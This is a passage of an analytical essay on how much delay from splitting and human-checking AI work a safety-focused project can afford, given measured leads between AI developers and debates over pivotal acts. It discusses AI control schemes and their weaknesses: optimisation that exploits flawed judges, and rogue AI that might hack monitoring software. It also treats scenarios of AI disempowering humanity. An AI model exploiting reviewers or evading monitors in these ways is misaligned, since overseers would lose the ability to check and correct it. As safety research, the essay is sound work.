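With a three-month lead and an act that takes a unified agent one month, σ must be below 4 in the first case and below 3 in the second. With a one-month lead and a six-month act, the limits fall to 1.17 and 0.17. Even a unified agent would exceed the second limit, because its σ is 1 by definition, and it would finish five months after a dangerous rival system appeared.

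If the rival has to do the work too, only the extra time caused by splitting counts against the lead. With a one-month lead, a project can finish a six-month act in time at σ = 1.1, which adds 0.6 months, but not at σ = 1.5, which adds three months. If the rival's system is dangerous as soon as it exists, the whole duration of the act counts. Many real cases would fall in between. If the rival's system becomes dangerous H months after it exists, the limit on σ is (L + H)/T, where L is the lead and T is how long the act takes without splitting, both in months.

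The lead also has to cover any preparation that can't start until the system exists. In the earlier illustration of iterated distillation, six rounds of training took 12 weeks. That would reduce a three-month lead to about a week and lower the limits for a one-month act from 4 and 3 to about 1.2 and 0.2.

### How much extra compute a project can afford

Suppose compute is the only limit on speed, and both projects keep all their chips busy. If the careful project has a times as much compute as its rival and must do κ times as much work, it takes σ = κ/a times as long. It can match the rival's pace only if κ is no larger than a. With twice the rival's compute, for example, it can do up to twice as much work without falling behind.

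A lead raises this limit to a × (1 + L/T), or to a × L/T if the rival's system is dangerous at once. With twice the rival's compute (a = 2), a three-month lead (L) and a one-month act (T), κ can be as high as 8, or 6 if the rival's system is dangerous at once. With half the rival's compute and the same lead, those limits fall to 2 and 1.5. Agent teams reached a κ of 5 to 10 on planning tasks in which each step depended on the last, so a project with little compute to spare couldn't split such work even with a good lead.

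Assuming that both projects keep all their chips busy puts the careful project at a disadvantage. A single unified agent can't use all the chips in a data centre, and a rival that runs many agents at once faces the diminishing returns described earlier, so the careful project could tolerate a larger κ. It would still have to keep σ within its limit, and σ also depends on the project's critical path and its reviewers.

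### What a month of lead is worth

If AI speeds up research, the same lead in months becomes a larger lead in capability. Suppose the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months. A project three months ahead can then complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as its rival. If AI triples the pace of research, those three months bring nine months of ordinary progress, and the ratio rises to 4.8.

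*A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* cites an analysis by the researcher Tom Davidson implying that "mere months" could separate roughly human-level AI from far more capable AI. If that transition took six months, a three-month lead would cover half of it. The leading project could use the time for more safety research or to build a system that completes the act sooner. Either use depends on AI speeding up the work the project needs.

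Human review would not speed up in the same way. In the hypothetical database project with 100 hours of blocking review, the unified agent took 42 days and the decomposed approach took 34. If the machines ran three times as fast, the unified agent would need 14 days and the decomposed approach about 23, because the engineer would still spend two and a half weeks reviewing. σ would rise from 0.8 to about 1.7. Instead of finishing about 8 days sooner than the unified agent, the decomposed approach would finish about 9 days later, at a time when each day of lead was worth more.

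### How far ahead the leaders are

Most estimates of the gap between AI developers compare released models. They usually take a model from the developer that is behind, find the first leading model that scored at least as well, and count the months between the two. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied this method to an index of hard benchmarks from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while closed models are available only through their developers' services.

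Progress comes in jumps, so a small change in a model's score can greatly change the estimated gap between open and closed models. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. The first closed model to score higher was Gemini 3 Pro, from five months earlier. If Kimi K2.6 had scored 150, it would have matched GPT-5, and the gap would have been eight and a half months. That 1.6-point difference is well within the margin of error. Averages over several models are more reliable, and Epoch AI found that the best open models since January 2026 were four months behind on average.

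The measured size of a lead also depends on the benchmarks used. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, estimates each model's ability from how many tasks of varying difficulty it solves. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model about level overall with GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about level on cyber tasks with Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Z.ai's own coding tests placed it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would make the gap two months at most.

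Private tests tend to show larger gaps than public ones, perhaps because developers can't train on them. On a public benchmark of software bugs, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting programs in other languages, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. *How far behind are open models?* reports that across 17 benchmarks, open models are 8–10 months behind on private tests and 4–6 months behind on public ones.

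Estimates of the gap between the US and China overlap with these, because the strongest open models have recently been Chinese. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. In April 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes the gap between the two countries' top models as almost completely closed. Some of the disagreement may come from easy benchmarks. GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 both scored above 95% on CAISI's three mathematics tests, so those tests are too easy to show a gap between them.

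The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, restarting the argument over America's AI lead. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 in a popular comparison of text answers, and suggested that an assumed American lead of six to 12 months might have collapsed. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) found that Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself had published.

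Government testers found that Kimi K3 clearly trails the best American models in cyber skills, which might matter more for a decisive act than the quality of text answers. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It never gained full control of a target program in 41 attempts, while those models succeeded on about 20. The testers did not convert this gap into months. For open models in general, the UK institute estimated a gap of four to seven months in cyber skills, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a gap of six to seven months.

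The gap may now be widening. Ahmed (2026) reported in late November, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on training models with the outputs of stronger ones.

The leading American companies are much closer to each other. On Epoch AI's index, Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place in November 2025. OpenAI took it back after 23 days, Google regained it 70 days later, and OpenAI passed Google again after another 14 days. OpenAI and Anthropic released models on the same day in February 2026 that scored within a point of each other. These differences are all smaller than the margins of error, so it isn't clear that any company had a real lead. Each may also have had stronger unreleased models, which would not appear in public scores.

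The table gives the limits on σ for three leads in this range. The first number in each cell applies if the rival must also do the work, and the second applies if its system is dangerous immediately.

| Lead | One-month act | Six-month act |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks, as between top American companies | 1.5 / 0.5 | 1.08 / 0.08 |
| Four months, as between closed and open models | 5 / 4 | 1.67 / 0.67 |
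| Seven months, as between the US and China | 8 / 7 | 2.17 / 1.17 |

A four-month lead would absorb a σ of 2.1, as in the database project with 400 hours of blocking review, if the act takes one month. If the act takes six months, the same σ would barely meet the easier condition even with a seven-month lead. If the nearest rival is another top American company, almost any slowdown is too much.

These figures only approximate L, the time the rival will need to reach the leader's present level. They measure how long ago the leader reached the rival's present level, which equals L only if the rival progresses as fast as the leader did. A project with several rivals has to plan for the nearest one that would act recklessly, which may not be the nearest overall.

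### How long safety work takes

A careful project may use up much of its lead before it has a system it trusts enough to attempt the act. Yudkowsky compared a responsible project, which hurries where it can but keeps its chance of success above 25%, with one that cuts every possible corner. If both projects had the same ideas and similar computing resources, he expected the responsible one to need at least 50% more serial time or two more years, whichever is less.

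If a corner-cutting project needed eight months to finish development, the responsible one would need at least four months more, which would use up a four-month lead. A seven-month lead would run out if the corner-cutting project needed 14 months.

Yudkowsky based this on analogies. For example, NASA has produced almost bug-free software for some projects at about 100 times the usual cost per line, and engineers do much more testing on space probes, which nobody can repair after launch. The analogies make a long delay plausible but don't measure one for AI. Some of his reasons also overlap with the delays from decomposition, such as waiting for a person to approve major steps and building a second AI to inspect the first. A project that adds his 50% to its own σ could count those delays twice.

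A single percentage may also be the wrong way to give the answer, because the safety work that AI needs could change as it becomes more capable. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) measures safety work and capability work in the same units, such as dollars or researcher-months. The safety tax at a given level of capability is the safety work needed divided by the capability work. Some problems are "once-and-done". Error-correcting codes solved the problem of noisy signals, and engineers can keep using them with little further work. Other problems are ongoing, such as computer security, where each new system gives attackers new openings.

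A project that decomposes its work can design its interfaces, build its testing tools and train its reviewers once, but it has to run votes and reviews on every new task.

Cotton-Barratt expects the safety tax on most dangerous technologies to start low, rise to a peak and then settle at a lasting level. Early versions can do little harm, and by the time the technology matures, researchers have found most of the easier ways to make it safe. How hard the peak is to get through depends mostly on its height, and then on how suddenly it arrives and how long it lasts. If a project makes a large jump in capability, almost all of its additional work might have to go to safety for a while.

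A brief spike in the safety tax could delay a project more than a steady tax would. Suppose the same team does all the work and ten months of capability work remain. A steady 10% tax adds one month. A 500% tax in just one of those months adds five months, which is longer than a four-month lead. Hiring more people would help only if the safety work can be split among them, and some of it may have to wait until the more capable system exists.

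Cotton-Barratt's tentative view is that the tax will probably peak when AI systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. Around that time, AI might automate capabilities research much faster than safety research, partly because capabilities are easier to measure. If so, the tax would peak when each month of lead matters most.

### How rivals affect each other's caution

So far we have treated the rival's behaviour as fixed, but each project may cut corners because it expects the others to. *Ten people on the inside* discusses a standard of caution that would make the overall risk from AI minimal if every developer followed it, but predicts that developers probably won't because of competitive pressure.

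*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this pressure. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins the race. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams, so at e = 1 it considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

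The model gives an exact answer for how much safety a lead can buy. Suppose that every team knows the others' capabilities, and the best team is ahead of the second by Δ. If the best team chooses safety s, the second can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the best team win is worth s(1 − e). The second team has no reason to cut corners as long as s − Δ is no greater than s(1 − e), or in other words

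s ≤ Δ/e

With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the best team chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls by half, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.6.

The table shows the chance of disaster when μ = 2 and e = 1, calculated from the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*. At μ = 2, the largest possible difference in capability counts twice as much in the race as dropping every precaution.

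| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

With more teams, the gap between the top two is usually smaller, so the winner can take fewer precautions without losing its lead. Knowledge can also reduce safety, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks. A team that knows neither its own strength nor its rivals' chooses a moderate level of safety based on its average chance of winning. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that real AI researchers were close to this state, because they did not know how hard AI would be to build. Public measurements of how many months each developer is behind move the world closer to the bottom row, at least for released models.

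The results have exceptions. When teams know only their own capabilities, extra teams can reduce the risk if capability matters enough. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because a weak team that takes risks rarely wins in a larger field. With two teams, low enmity and a small μ, knowing everyone's capability can also be safer than knowing only one's own. At μ = 0.5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% when teams know everyone's capability and 78% when they know only their own.

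The model also assumes that safety slows every team by the same amount, however rich it is. quevivasbien's *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* summarises a later model, written with Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu, in which projects divide their spending between safety and performance, and the price of compute affects the choice. A project with twice its rival's budget could match its rival's performance spending and still have at least half its money left for safety. The limit on κ is similar, since a project with twice its rival's compute can run at a κ of 2 without falling behind.

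The model does not show that every team should hide its progress. *AI race*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that a culture of secrecy could make it harder for rivals to trust one another. Less trust would make it harder for them to agree to slow down together, and talk of a winner-take-all race could have the same effect.

*Alignment Tax* describes Christiano's distinction between finding ways to pay the tax, for instance through coordination, and finding ways to reduce it. More efficient checking and better division of the work reduce the tax by lowering σ. An agreement that delays a rival by two months helps a project pay the tax by adding two months to L. This raises both limits on σ by 2 for a one-month act, but by only 0.33 for a six-month act.

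## Whether the extra cost rules out a decisive act

The limits on σ matter only if limited, checked workers can carry out a pivotal act. Yudkowsky thinks they can't. His 2022 list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone includes the claim that no AI is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to stop its rivals. If he is right, a project could have the time and money for all the splitting and checking it wanted and still fail.

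### Too weak to stop anyone

Yudkowsky expects that about two years after the leading project can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, because algorithms will keep improving and chips will remain common. This creates a deadline. If the strongest developers all hold back, they only postpone it, because weaker groups will eventually be able to build the same thing. Building a harmless AI therefore doesn't solve the problem by itself. Yudkowsky compares it to building a sponge, which is also harmless but won't stop another company from destroying the world six months later.

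Somebody has to stop the others, and he argues that a weak AI can't help. If the act takes no more ability than people already have, people could do it today without AI, but nobody has found such an act. If it takes more, the AI that performs it can do things its operators couldn't work out for themselves, so they can no longer rely on its weakness for protection. Its safety then depends on its goals, which the project has to get right on its first dangerous attempt.

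Decomposition offers one way around this, because it increases the amount of work done without making any one worker more capable. No group of people could have written 13 million lines of machine-checked proof in 11 days, although people can write lines of that kind. An act might likewise need only ordinary work, but more of it than people could do. That possibility weakens the inference that only a dangerous mind could do what people can't. But nobody has named an act of this sort that would clearly stop every rival, and a million individually harmless workers could still do something harmful together.

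Other critics reply that AI improves gradually, so there will be time to practise on systems that are nearly strong enough. One commenter on the list pointed out that gradual progress helps only if AI becomes strong enough for the act before it becomes dangerous. Otherwise, a slow approach just means the project spends longer with a dangerous system that can't yet do the job.

Practice also takes time. Another commenter proposed raising the stakes, the length of tasks and the AI's autonomy a little at a time. Yudkowsky asked what the project would do this way before a rival destroyed the world six months later. His estimates of the time available vary widely. In Ngo and Yudkowsky, a written debate from September 2021 with Richard Ngo, an AI governance researcher, he guessed that AGI would be limited to a few projects for three months to two years, and only if many social problems had gone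 well.

If we treat that period as the lead, the largest σ that lets a six-month act finish in time with a three-month lead is 1.5 if the rival must also do the work, and 0.5 if its system is dangerous at once. With a two-year lead, the limits are 5 and 4. Five three-week rounds of practice would take longer than a three-month lead, but only about a seventh of a two-year one. The objection about iteration is therefore very strong at the short end of his range and fairly weak at the long end.

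### Plans that people can read

Ngo suggested that an AI could write plans for people to read, without carrying them out. Yudkowsky replied that this might make little difference. If an AI designs a machine that nobody else understands, it hardly matters whether the AI sends the design straight to a laboratory or a person reads and retypes it first. On this view, having people read plans they can't judge adds to σ without improving safety.

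Ngo then asked about an AI that gives only a short, high-level plan. Yudkowsky answered that he could easily write a program that prints an instruction to go and save the world, but that a useful plan is hard to find and the danger lies in the search for it. The AI has to understand a complicated world and steer through it accurately to find such a plan, and people reading a summary can't easily tell what outcome it is steering toward.

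He conceded that an AI that plans only for imaginary situations would be somewhat safer, but he thought that giving it the real situation as input would turn it into an ordinary planner. Nate Soares, who moderated the debate, added that a plan strong enough to work must correct its course when circumstances change. This is also true when people and AI re-plan together at every step. So dividing a plan among a thousand workers doesn't change what the plan does when they carry it out. It does give people a thousand chances to stop it, which helps if a bad intention is visible in any single piece.

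Yudkowsky did accept one tactic that resembles decomposition, limiting how much an AI can hold in view, raising the limit slowly, and stopping as soon as the AI can do the job. He expected it to help a little but gave two reasons not to rely on it. Information from outside the limit can leak back in through anything the AI stores, and the AI's abilities can extend beyond its training conditions. He recalled a model trained on stretches of about 380 tokens that later handled about 4,000. The first problem applies to agent teams, which need shared storage like the graph in the Fermat project.

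He made a much larger exception for mathematics. He said that if a machine-readable proof of some theorem would save the world, he would switch to that research immediately, because an AI might find the proof without modelling people or the physical world. Automatic proof checking has improved greatly since then. But he knew of no pivotal act that consists of a proof, and no proof from 2026 has turned out to be one.

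For other work, people or weaker AIs have to judge the result. A commenter defended this, arguing that checking is easier than creating and that developers can make human judges more reliable by splitting up the judging and giving them AI-written critiques. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful search aimed at a flawed judge will find whatever exploits the flaws. This gets worse as tasks get harder, because sound designs become rarer. Suppose that one candidate design in a billion is sound, and that the judges accept every sound design but also one bad design in a million. Only about one in a thousand of the designs that pass is sound, however many the AI tries. On an easier task, where one candidate in a thousand is sound, the same judges would pass a set of designs of which 99.9% were sound.

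A second, fully independent check with the same error rate would fix the harder case, since a bad design would then get past both only once in a trillion. This is a good reason to use varied checks, but they have to be really different, because a search that finds a flaw shared by both checks can get a bad design past both.

Human review also takes time. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a post revisiting Yudkowsky's list, thought people might need months or years to understand a complicated machine well enough to know that it would do only what its designers said. If it took years, the review alone would last longer than any measured lead between AI developers. The commenter also cited Yudkowsky's view that if people can fully foresee the effects of an AI's actions, the AI must be much weaker than they are in that area.

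This last claim seems too strong for work that a program can check, since a person can rely on a proof without being able to find it. It is more convincing for actions in an open world with other people in it. Designs that a project can test without understanding fall between these two cases. A reader of the 2021 debate proposed testing them in simulations and isolated laboratories, with an AI whose knowledge is mostly limited to physics and chemistry. Physical tests would lengthen the critical path.

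### Using limited AI to buy time

The commenter who favoured small steps answered Yudkowsky's question by saying that limited systems could do alignment research, set up regulatory bodies and run monitoring. Ngo had similarly suggested in 2021 that AI might help the United States and China monitor AI projects well enough to cooperate without fearing that the other was racing in secret, or produce evidence of the danger strong enough to persuade leaders to slow down.

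Yudkowsky rejected each of these. He thought alignment research would need a more dangerous AI than his own preferred acts would, because the AI would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail. He thought effective monitoring was politically impossible, and that any monitoring governments would accept would be too weak once the know-how had spread. He also saw little for an AI to contribute to monitoring, since governments could already start it. And he thought an AI with superhuman power to persuade leaders would be about the worst kind to try to make safe.

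The objection to alignment research depends on how far each advance takes the AI beyond the systems people already understand. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* argues that developers need methods that carry over from each model to the next, not methods that work all the way from an old model to a superintelligence. The commenter replied that developers would still have to hope that the AI does nothing drastic before they update their defences. A project that uses AI to check its successor has to repeat the checks at every step, so this approach suits a long lead better than a short one.

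None of these measures has to be pivotal to be useful. If a measure takes a unified agent T months and delays the nearest rival by d months, it increases the lead as long as

σ < d/T

Suppose that a unified agent needs one month to set up a monitoring scheme that delays rivals by three months, and that the project stops its main work in the meantime. At σ = 2, setup takes two months and the project gains a month of lead. At σ = 4, it takes four months and the project loses a month. A series of such measures could keep a project ahead for a long time without any single decisive act. Yudkowsky's deadline suggests that the series gets harder to continue, since each new measure has to restrain more groups, including weaker ones.

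Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021), a later debate in the same series, has some evidence on how well agreements work. Carl Shulman, one of the three researchers behind the racing model described earlier, said that the treaty banning biological weapons had no verification provisions because the great powers didn't care much about those weapons. Treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons had them, and they worked. He thought the likely equivalent for AI was a statement of safety principles that every developer would sign and then ignore.

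Yudkowsky thought that governments might be able to control the supply of AI chips if only a few places can make them. But nuclear weapons don't earn money, and people know what sets them off. He expected AI, by contrast, to earn more and more as developers made it more powerful, until it passed a dangerous threshold that nobody had identified.

Better software also weakens controls on chips. Ngo cited an OpenAI estimate that algorithms had become 44 times more efficient over seven years, so the computing power needed for a given result halved about every 15 months. At that rate, an agreement that held rivals to a sixteenth of the leader's computing power would put them four halvings, or about five years, behind. If the requirement halved every four months, they would be 16 months behind. Either delay would be far longer than the measured leads and, at a σ of 2, would leave time for a six-month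 act. Yudkowsky worried about a new kind of AI that needed so little hardware that governments would have to control individual chips.

### Spreading the act over many institutions

Critch accepts that no weak pivotal act exists but draws a different conclusion. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he argues that the danger lies in one institution trying to change the whole world alone. A company that plans to disable everyone else's computers frightens its rivals into racing, and it has to hire people willing to break laws and cross borders for their idea of the greater good. He prefers a pivotal process, in which many states and companies each make part of the change. His example is an "AI immune system", which combines a much more secure internet with equipment in many countries that can shut down computers running rogue AI agents.

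In the comments, Yudkowsky objected that the proposal sounds gentle only because it is vague. Somebody would have to monitor every computer in the world, decide what happens to countries that refuse, and control the equipment. He said he used the example of destroying all GPUs to be open about how frightening such measures are. Another commenter added that software able to recognise rogue AI would be complicated and need frequent updates, so a capable AI could probably hack it.

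A pivotal process increases T, because negotiations add sequential steps, but it also increases the lead, because rivals who join no longer compete. Each top American company is perhaps two weeks ahead of the next, but if they joined one process, its nearest competitor would be about four months behind. For an act that takes a unified agent six months, this would raise the limit on σ from 1.08 to 1.67 if the rival must also do the work. If negotiations doubled T to a year, the limit would be 1.33, still higher than for a company acting alone. In either case the process would fail the harder test, in which the rival's system is dangerous at once, because the companies would have only four months to finish the act.

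*The Problem*, a later essay from Yudkowsky's side of the debate, goes further and argues that the main way to avoid catastrophe is not to build superintelligence, at least for a long time. An effective halt would end the race, so a careful project could take as long as it needed. The hard part would be reaching and enforcing the halt, which is the sort of agreement Yudkowsky doubted in 2021.

### Whether keeping up is enough

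In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano agrees that powerful AI has a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, and that the world might respond badly even if most people recognised the danger. He also expects AI to go from having a large effect on the world to transforming it beyond recognition within years, possibly months.

But he doubts that safety depends on a single act. He wants AI that can run factories, write software and manage militaries about as well as unaligned AI can, so that people can compete with a smaller coalition that uses unaligned AI freely. That AI would also help with alignment research and with designing and enforcing agreements between laboratories. He thinks many kinds of limited systems could speed up research, so researchers should aim for safe AI that is broadly competitive and spend less effort on scenarios that depend on one decisive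 task.

This is a demanding standard for decomposition. A project attempting a pivotal act incurs the overhead κ on one job, after which the race is over, while the careful coalition in Christiano's picture incurs it on everything for as long as the competition lasts. The coalition's advantage is its size. If computing power decides the contest, a coalition whose methods use κ times as much of it needs at least κ/(1 + κ) of the world's total to keep up. At κ = 4, that is 80%.

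Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, replied that competitiveness isn't the main disagreement. He argued that even if safe AI were exactly as capable as unsafe AI five years after the invention of AGI, people would have to perform a pivotal act immediately or die, because an attacker may need to succeed only once while defenders have to protect everyone. If defending takes D times as much work as attacking, the formula becomes κD/(1 + κD) for the share of computing power the careful coalition needs.

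| Compute ratio κ | Share needed if defence and attack take equal work | Share needed if defence takes ten times the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 91% |
| 2 | 67% | 95% |
| 4 | 80% | 98% |
| 10 | 91% | 99% |

These figures are illustrations, since nobody has measured D for advanced AI and it surely differs between kinds of attack. They do show that the extra cost still matters despite Bensinger's objection. If attackers have a tenfold advantage, the careful coalition needs 91% of the world's computing power even if safety adds no cost. A κ of 4 cuts the share it can leave to others from 9% to about 2%. If some attacks can't be defended against at all, D has no finite value and no share is enough, so only stopping the attacker in advance would work.

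Christiano answered that the balance between attack and defence will shift gradually, as it has with terrorism. People can respond by building defences against particular technologies, restricting access to dangerous ones, and eventually making much stronger international agreements, perhaps including a world government. He thought such a government was more likely to come from gradual politics or conflict between states than from an AI laboratory taking over. He also said that counting the time available in calendar years was misleading, because if AI does most of the thinking, five years could contain what would otherwise be centuries of research and planning.

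The point about time is good for work that AI can do and check. But human review doesn't speed up as AI does, and neither does politics if elected governments still make the decisions. A heavily reviewed approach would so gain much less from the extra time Christiano describes than a lightly reviewed one.

Much of the dispute depends on whether one AI system could gain overwhelming power within days or weeks. If so, having been equally good at ordinary work a month earlier gives little protection, and somebody has to act first. If power shifts more slowly, slightly weaker AI will already have taken the easy opportunities, as another participant pointed out, and even a project that wanted to perform a pivotal act would need competitive AI to do it. Both σ and κ matter in either case, but σ matters more if there is a sudden jump, and κ matters more in a long competition.

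### Rivals run teams too

So far the baseline has mostly been one unified agent, but the likely rivals use teams of agents. Anthropic has run 1,000 agents on one mathematical project, OpenAI's coding models can delegate to subagents, and Moonshot's can direct hundreds. Such a rival also spends compute on repeated reading, messages and duplicated work. If its κ is 3 and the careful project's is 4, the careful project uses only a third more compute than its rival.

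This makes decomposition look much cheaper, but it can make it look slower. In the invented database project, the decomposed version with 100 hours of blocking review finishes in 34 days, eight days sooner than a unified agent. A rival that ran the same team without any review would finish in 17 days. Compared with that rival, the reviewed project has a σ of 2 and finishes 17 days later, so it would lose the race even with a two-week lead, though it would beat a unified agent.

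The comparison matters only if the rival has to finish some work before its system is dangerous. Otherwise, how the rival organises its agents makes no difference.

Besides checking, the careful project loses time by limiting each worker's context, while a rival can give every worker all the context it wants. In the writing and coding experiments described earlier, workers without the full context needed about 40% more time for the same output, before any checking. A reckless rival can also choose its method for each task, using a team where one helps and a single agent where one doesn't. On closely connected design work it will probably choose the single agent, and the careful project's disadvantage then includes all the extra time and money that splitting the work takes.

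Both sides may also do some of the same checking. Anthropic's 1,000-agent run, for example, included several safety checks. If the nearest rival takes similar precautions, only the careful project's additional checks put it at a disadvantage. A project can't plan on that, because the rival it most needs to beat is the one that skips these precautions.

### Three illustrations

The three cases below are invented. Each is a small version of a measure that critics of the single decisive act have proposed (defence, monitoring or alignment research), and none would be pivotal alone. In each case, the rival has a job of the same size and does it as fast as it can without human review. Both sides can run 500 agents at once, and experts work six hours every day.

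Suppose ten thousand widely used programs need repairs that would take one agent 1,000 days. The rival's team has a κ of 3, so its 500 agents need six days for the work and up to four more for the critical path. The careful project also wants a machine-checked proof for each program, which raises its κ to 4 and its time to 14 days. Before that work starts, five experts spend 120 hours, or four days, agreeing on what the proofs must establish.

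An international agreement produces 5,000 inspection reports on data centres, and somebody must decide which ones contain signs of a violation. One agent would need 500 days to read them. The rival's team, at κ = 2, finishes in five days. The careful project's agents, at κ = 3, finish in six, but an expert also spends an hour on each report. That review takes twenty experts 42 days, starting the day after the first reports are ready.

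**Designing an alignment method.** The task is a chain of closely connected ideas, which the rival's single agent could work through in 60 days. Splitting the work gives a κ of 6 and lengthens the chain to 90 days, because workers have to explain their ideas to one another. Five experts also hold 12 three-day design reviews, and work stops during each one.

| | Repairing software | Reading reports | Alignment method |
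|---|---|---|---|
| κ against one agent | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| κ against the rival's method | 1.3 | 1.5 | 6 |
| σ against one agent | 0.02 | 0.09 | 2.1 |
| σ against the rival's method | 1.8 | 8.6 | 2.1 |
| Expert review | 120 hours | 5,000 hours | 1,080 hours |
| Careful project's time | 18 days | 43 days | 126 days |
| Rival's time | 10 days | 5 days | 60 days |
| Lead needed if the rival must also do its work | 8 days | 38 days | 66 days |
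| Lead needed if the rival's system is dangerous at once | 18 days | 43 days | 126 days |

With a two-week lead, the project has time only for the software repairs, and only if the rival must also finish its own work. A four-month lead is enough for the first two tasks whether or not the rival has work to finish, but it is enough for the alignment method only if the rival does. A seven-month lead is enough for all three, provided that the decomposed approach can find the method.

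Whether the software repairs can still win the race depends most on how much of the work a program can judge. If no proof is possible for 5% of the programs and an expert needs two hours for each, that adds 1,000 hours of work, which would take five experts 33 days. The project would then take at least 37 days and could no longer win with a two-week lead. Doubling κ would add only eight days, which the project could avoid by running twice as many agents. The experts' choice of what to prove also matters, because a proof of the wrong statement passes every automatic check.

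The completion date for the inspection reports depends almost entirely on expert time. If κ tripled to 9, the agents would still finish in 12 days, long before the experts, so the date wouldn't change. Doubling the number of experts from 20 to 40 would shorten the project to about 22 days. If an AI filter sent only one report in five to an expert, 20 experts would need about eight days, and the careful project would finish within about a week of its rival. The filter might miss violations that matter, though, so the project would be trading a known delay for a risk that is hard to measure.

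The alignment method depends most on the chance that the separate pieces ever produce the necessary idea. Yudkowsky told Ngo that science needs shallow steps, many medium ones and an occasional very deep one. The deep steps include discarding the assumptions behind earlier answers and finding new ways to represent the question. He couldn't rule out that a scientist could do skilful work with 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour, but he thought it unlikely. Such a scientist would have 600,000 shallow thoughts in place of each deep one, so even if a shallow thought took only a thousandth of the compute of a deep one, κ would be 600.

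Ngo expected people to find increasingly clever ways to get more work out of narrow systems. The split-evidence experiments described earlier give his view mixed support, since only the best model's agents usually pooled their facts well enough to choose correctly. But combining facts the agents already have is easier than having a new idea, so pooling them successfully wouldn't prove Yudkowsky wrong.

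Suppose that each 126-day attempt has a 50% chance of finding the method, and that the project learns only at the end of an attempt whether it has failed. With a seven-month lead, the project has time for two attempts if the rival must also do its work before its system is dangerous, which gives a 75% chance of success. If the rival's system is dangerous at once, the project has time for only one attempt and a 50% chance. With a four-month lead, those chances fall to 50% and zero. Halving the review time would shorten each attempt to 108 days and raise the chance in the last case from zero to 50%, so review is worth improving. But if combining the pieces of work can never produce the idea behind the method, the chance is zero regardless of the lead, the number of experts or the amount of compute.
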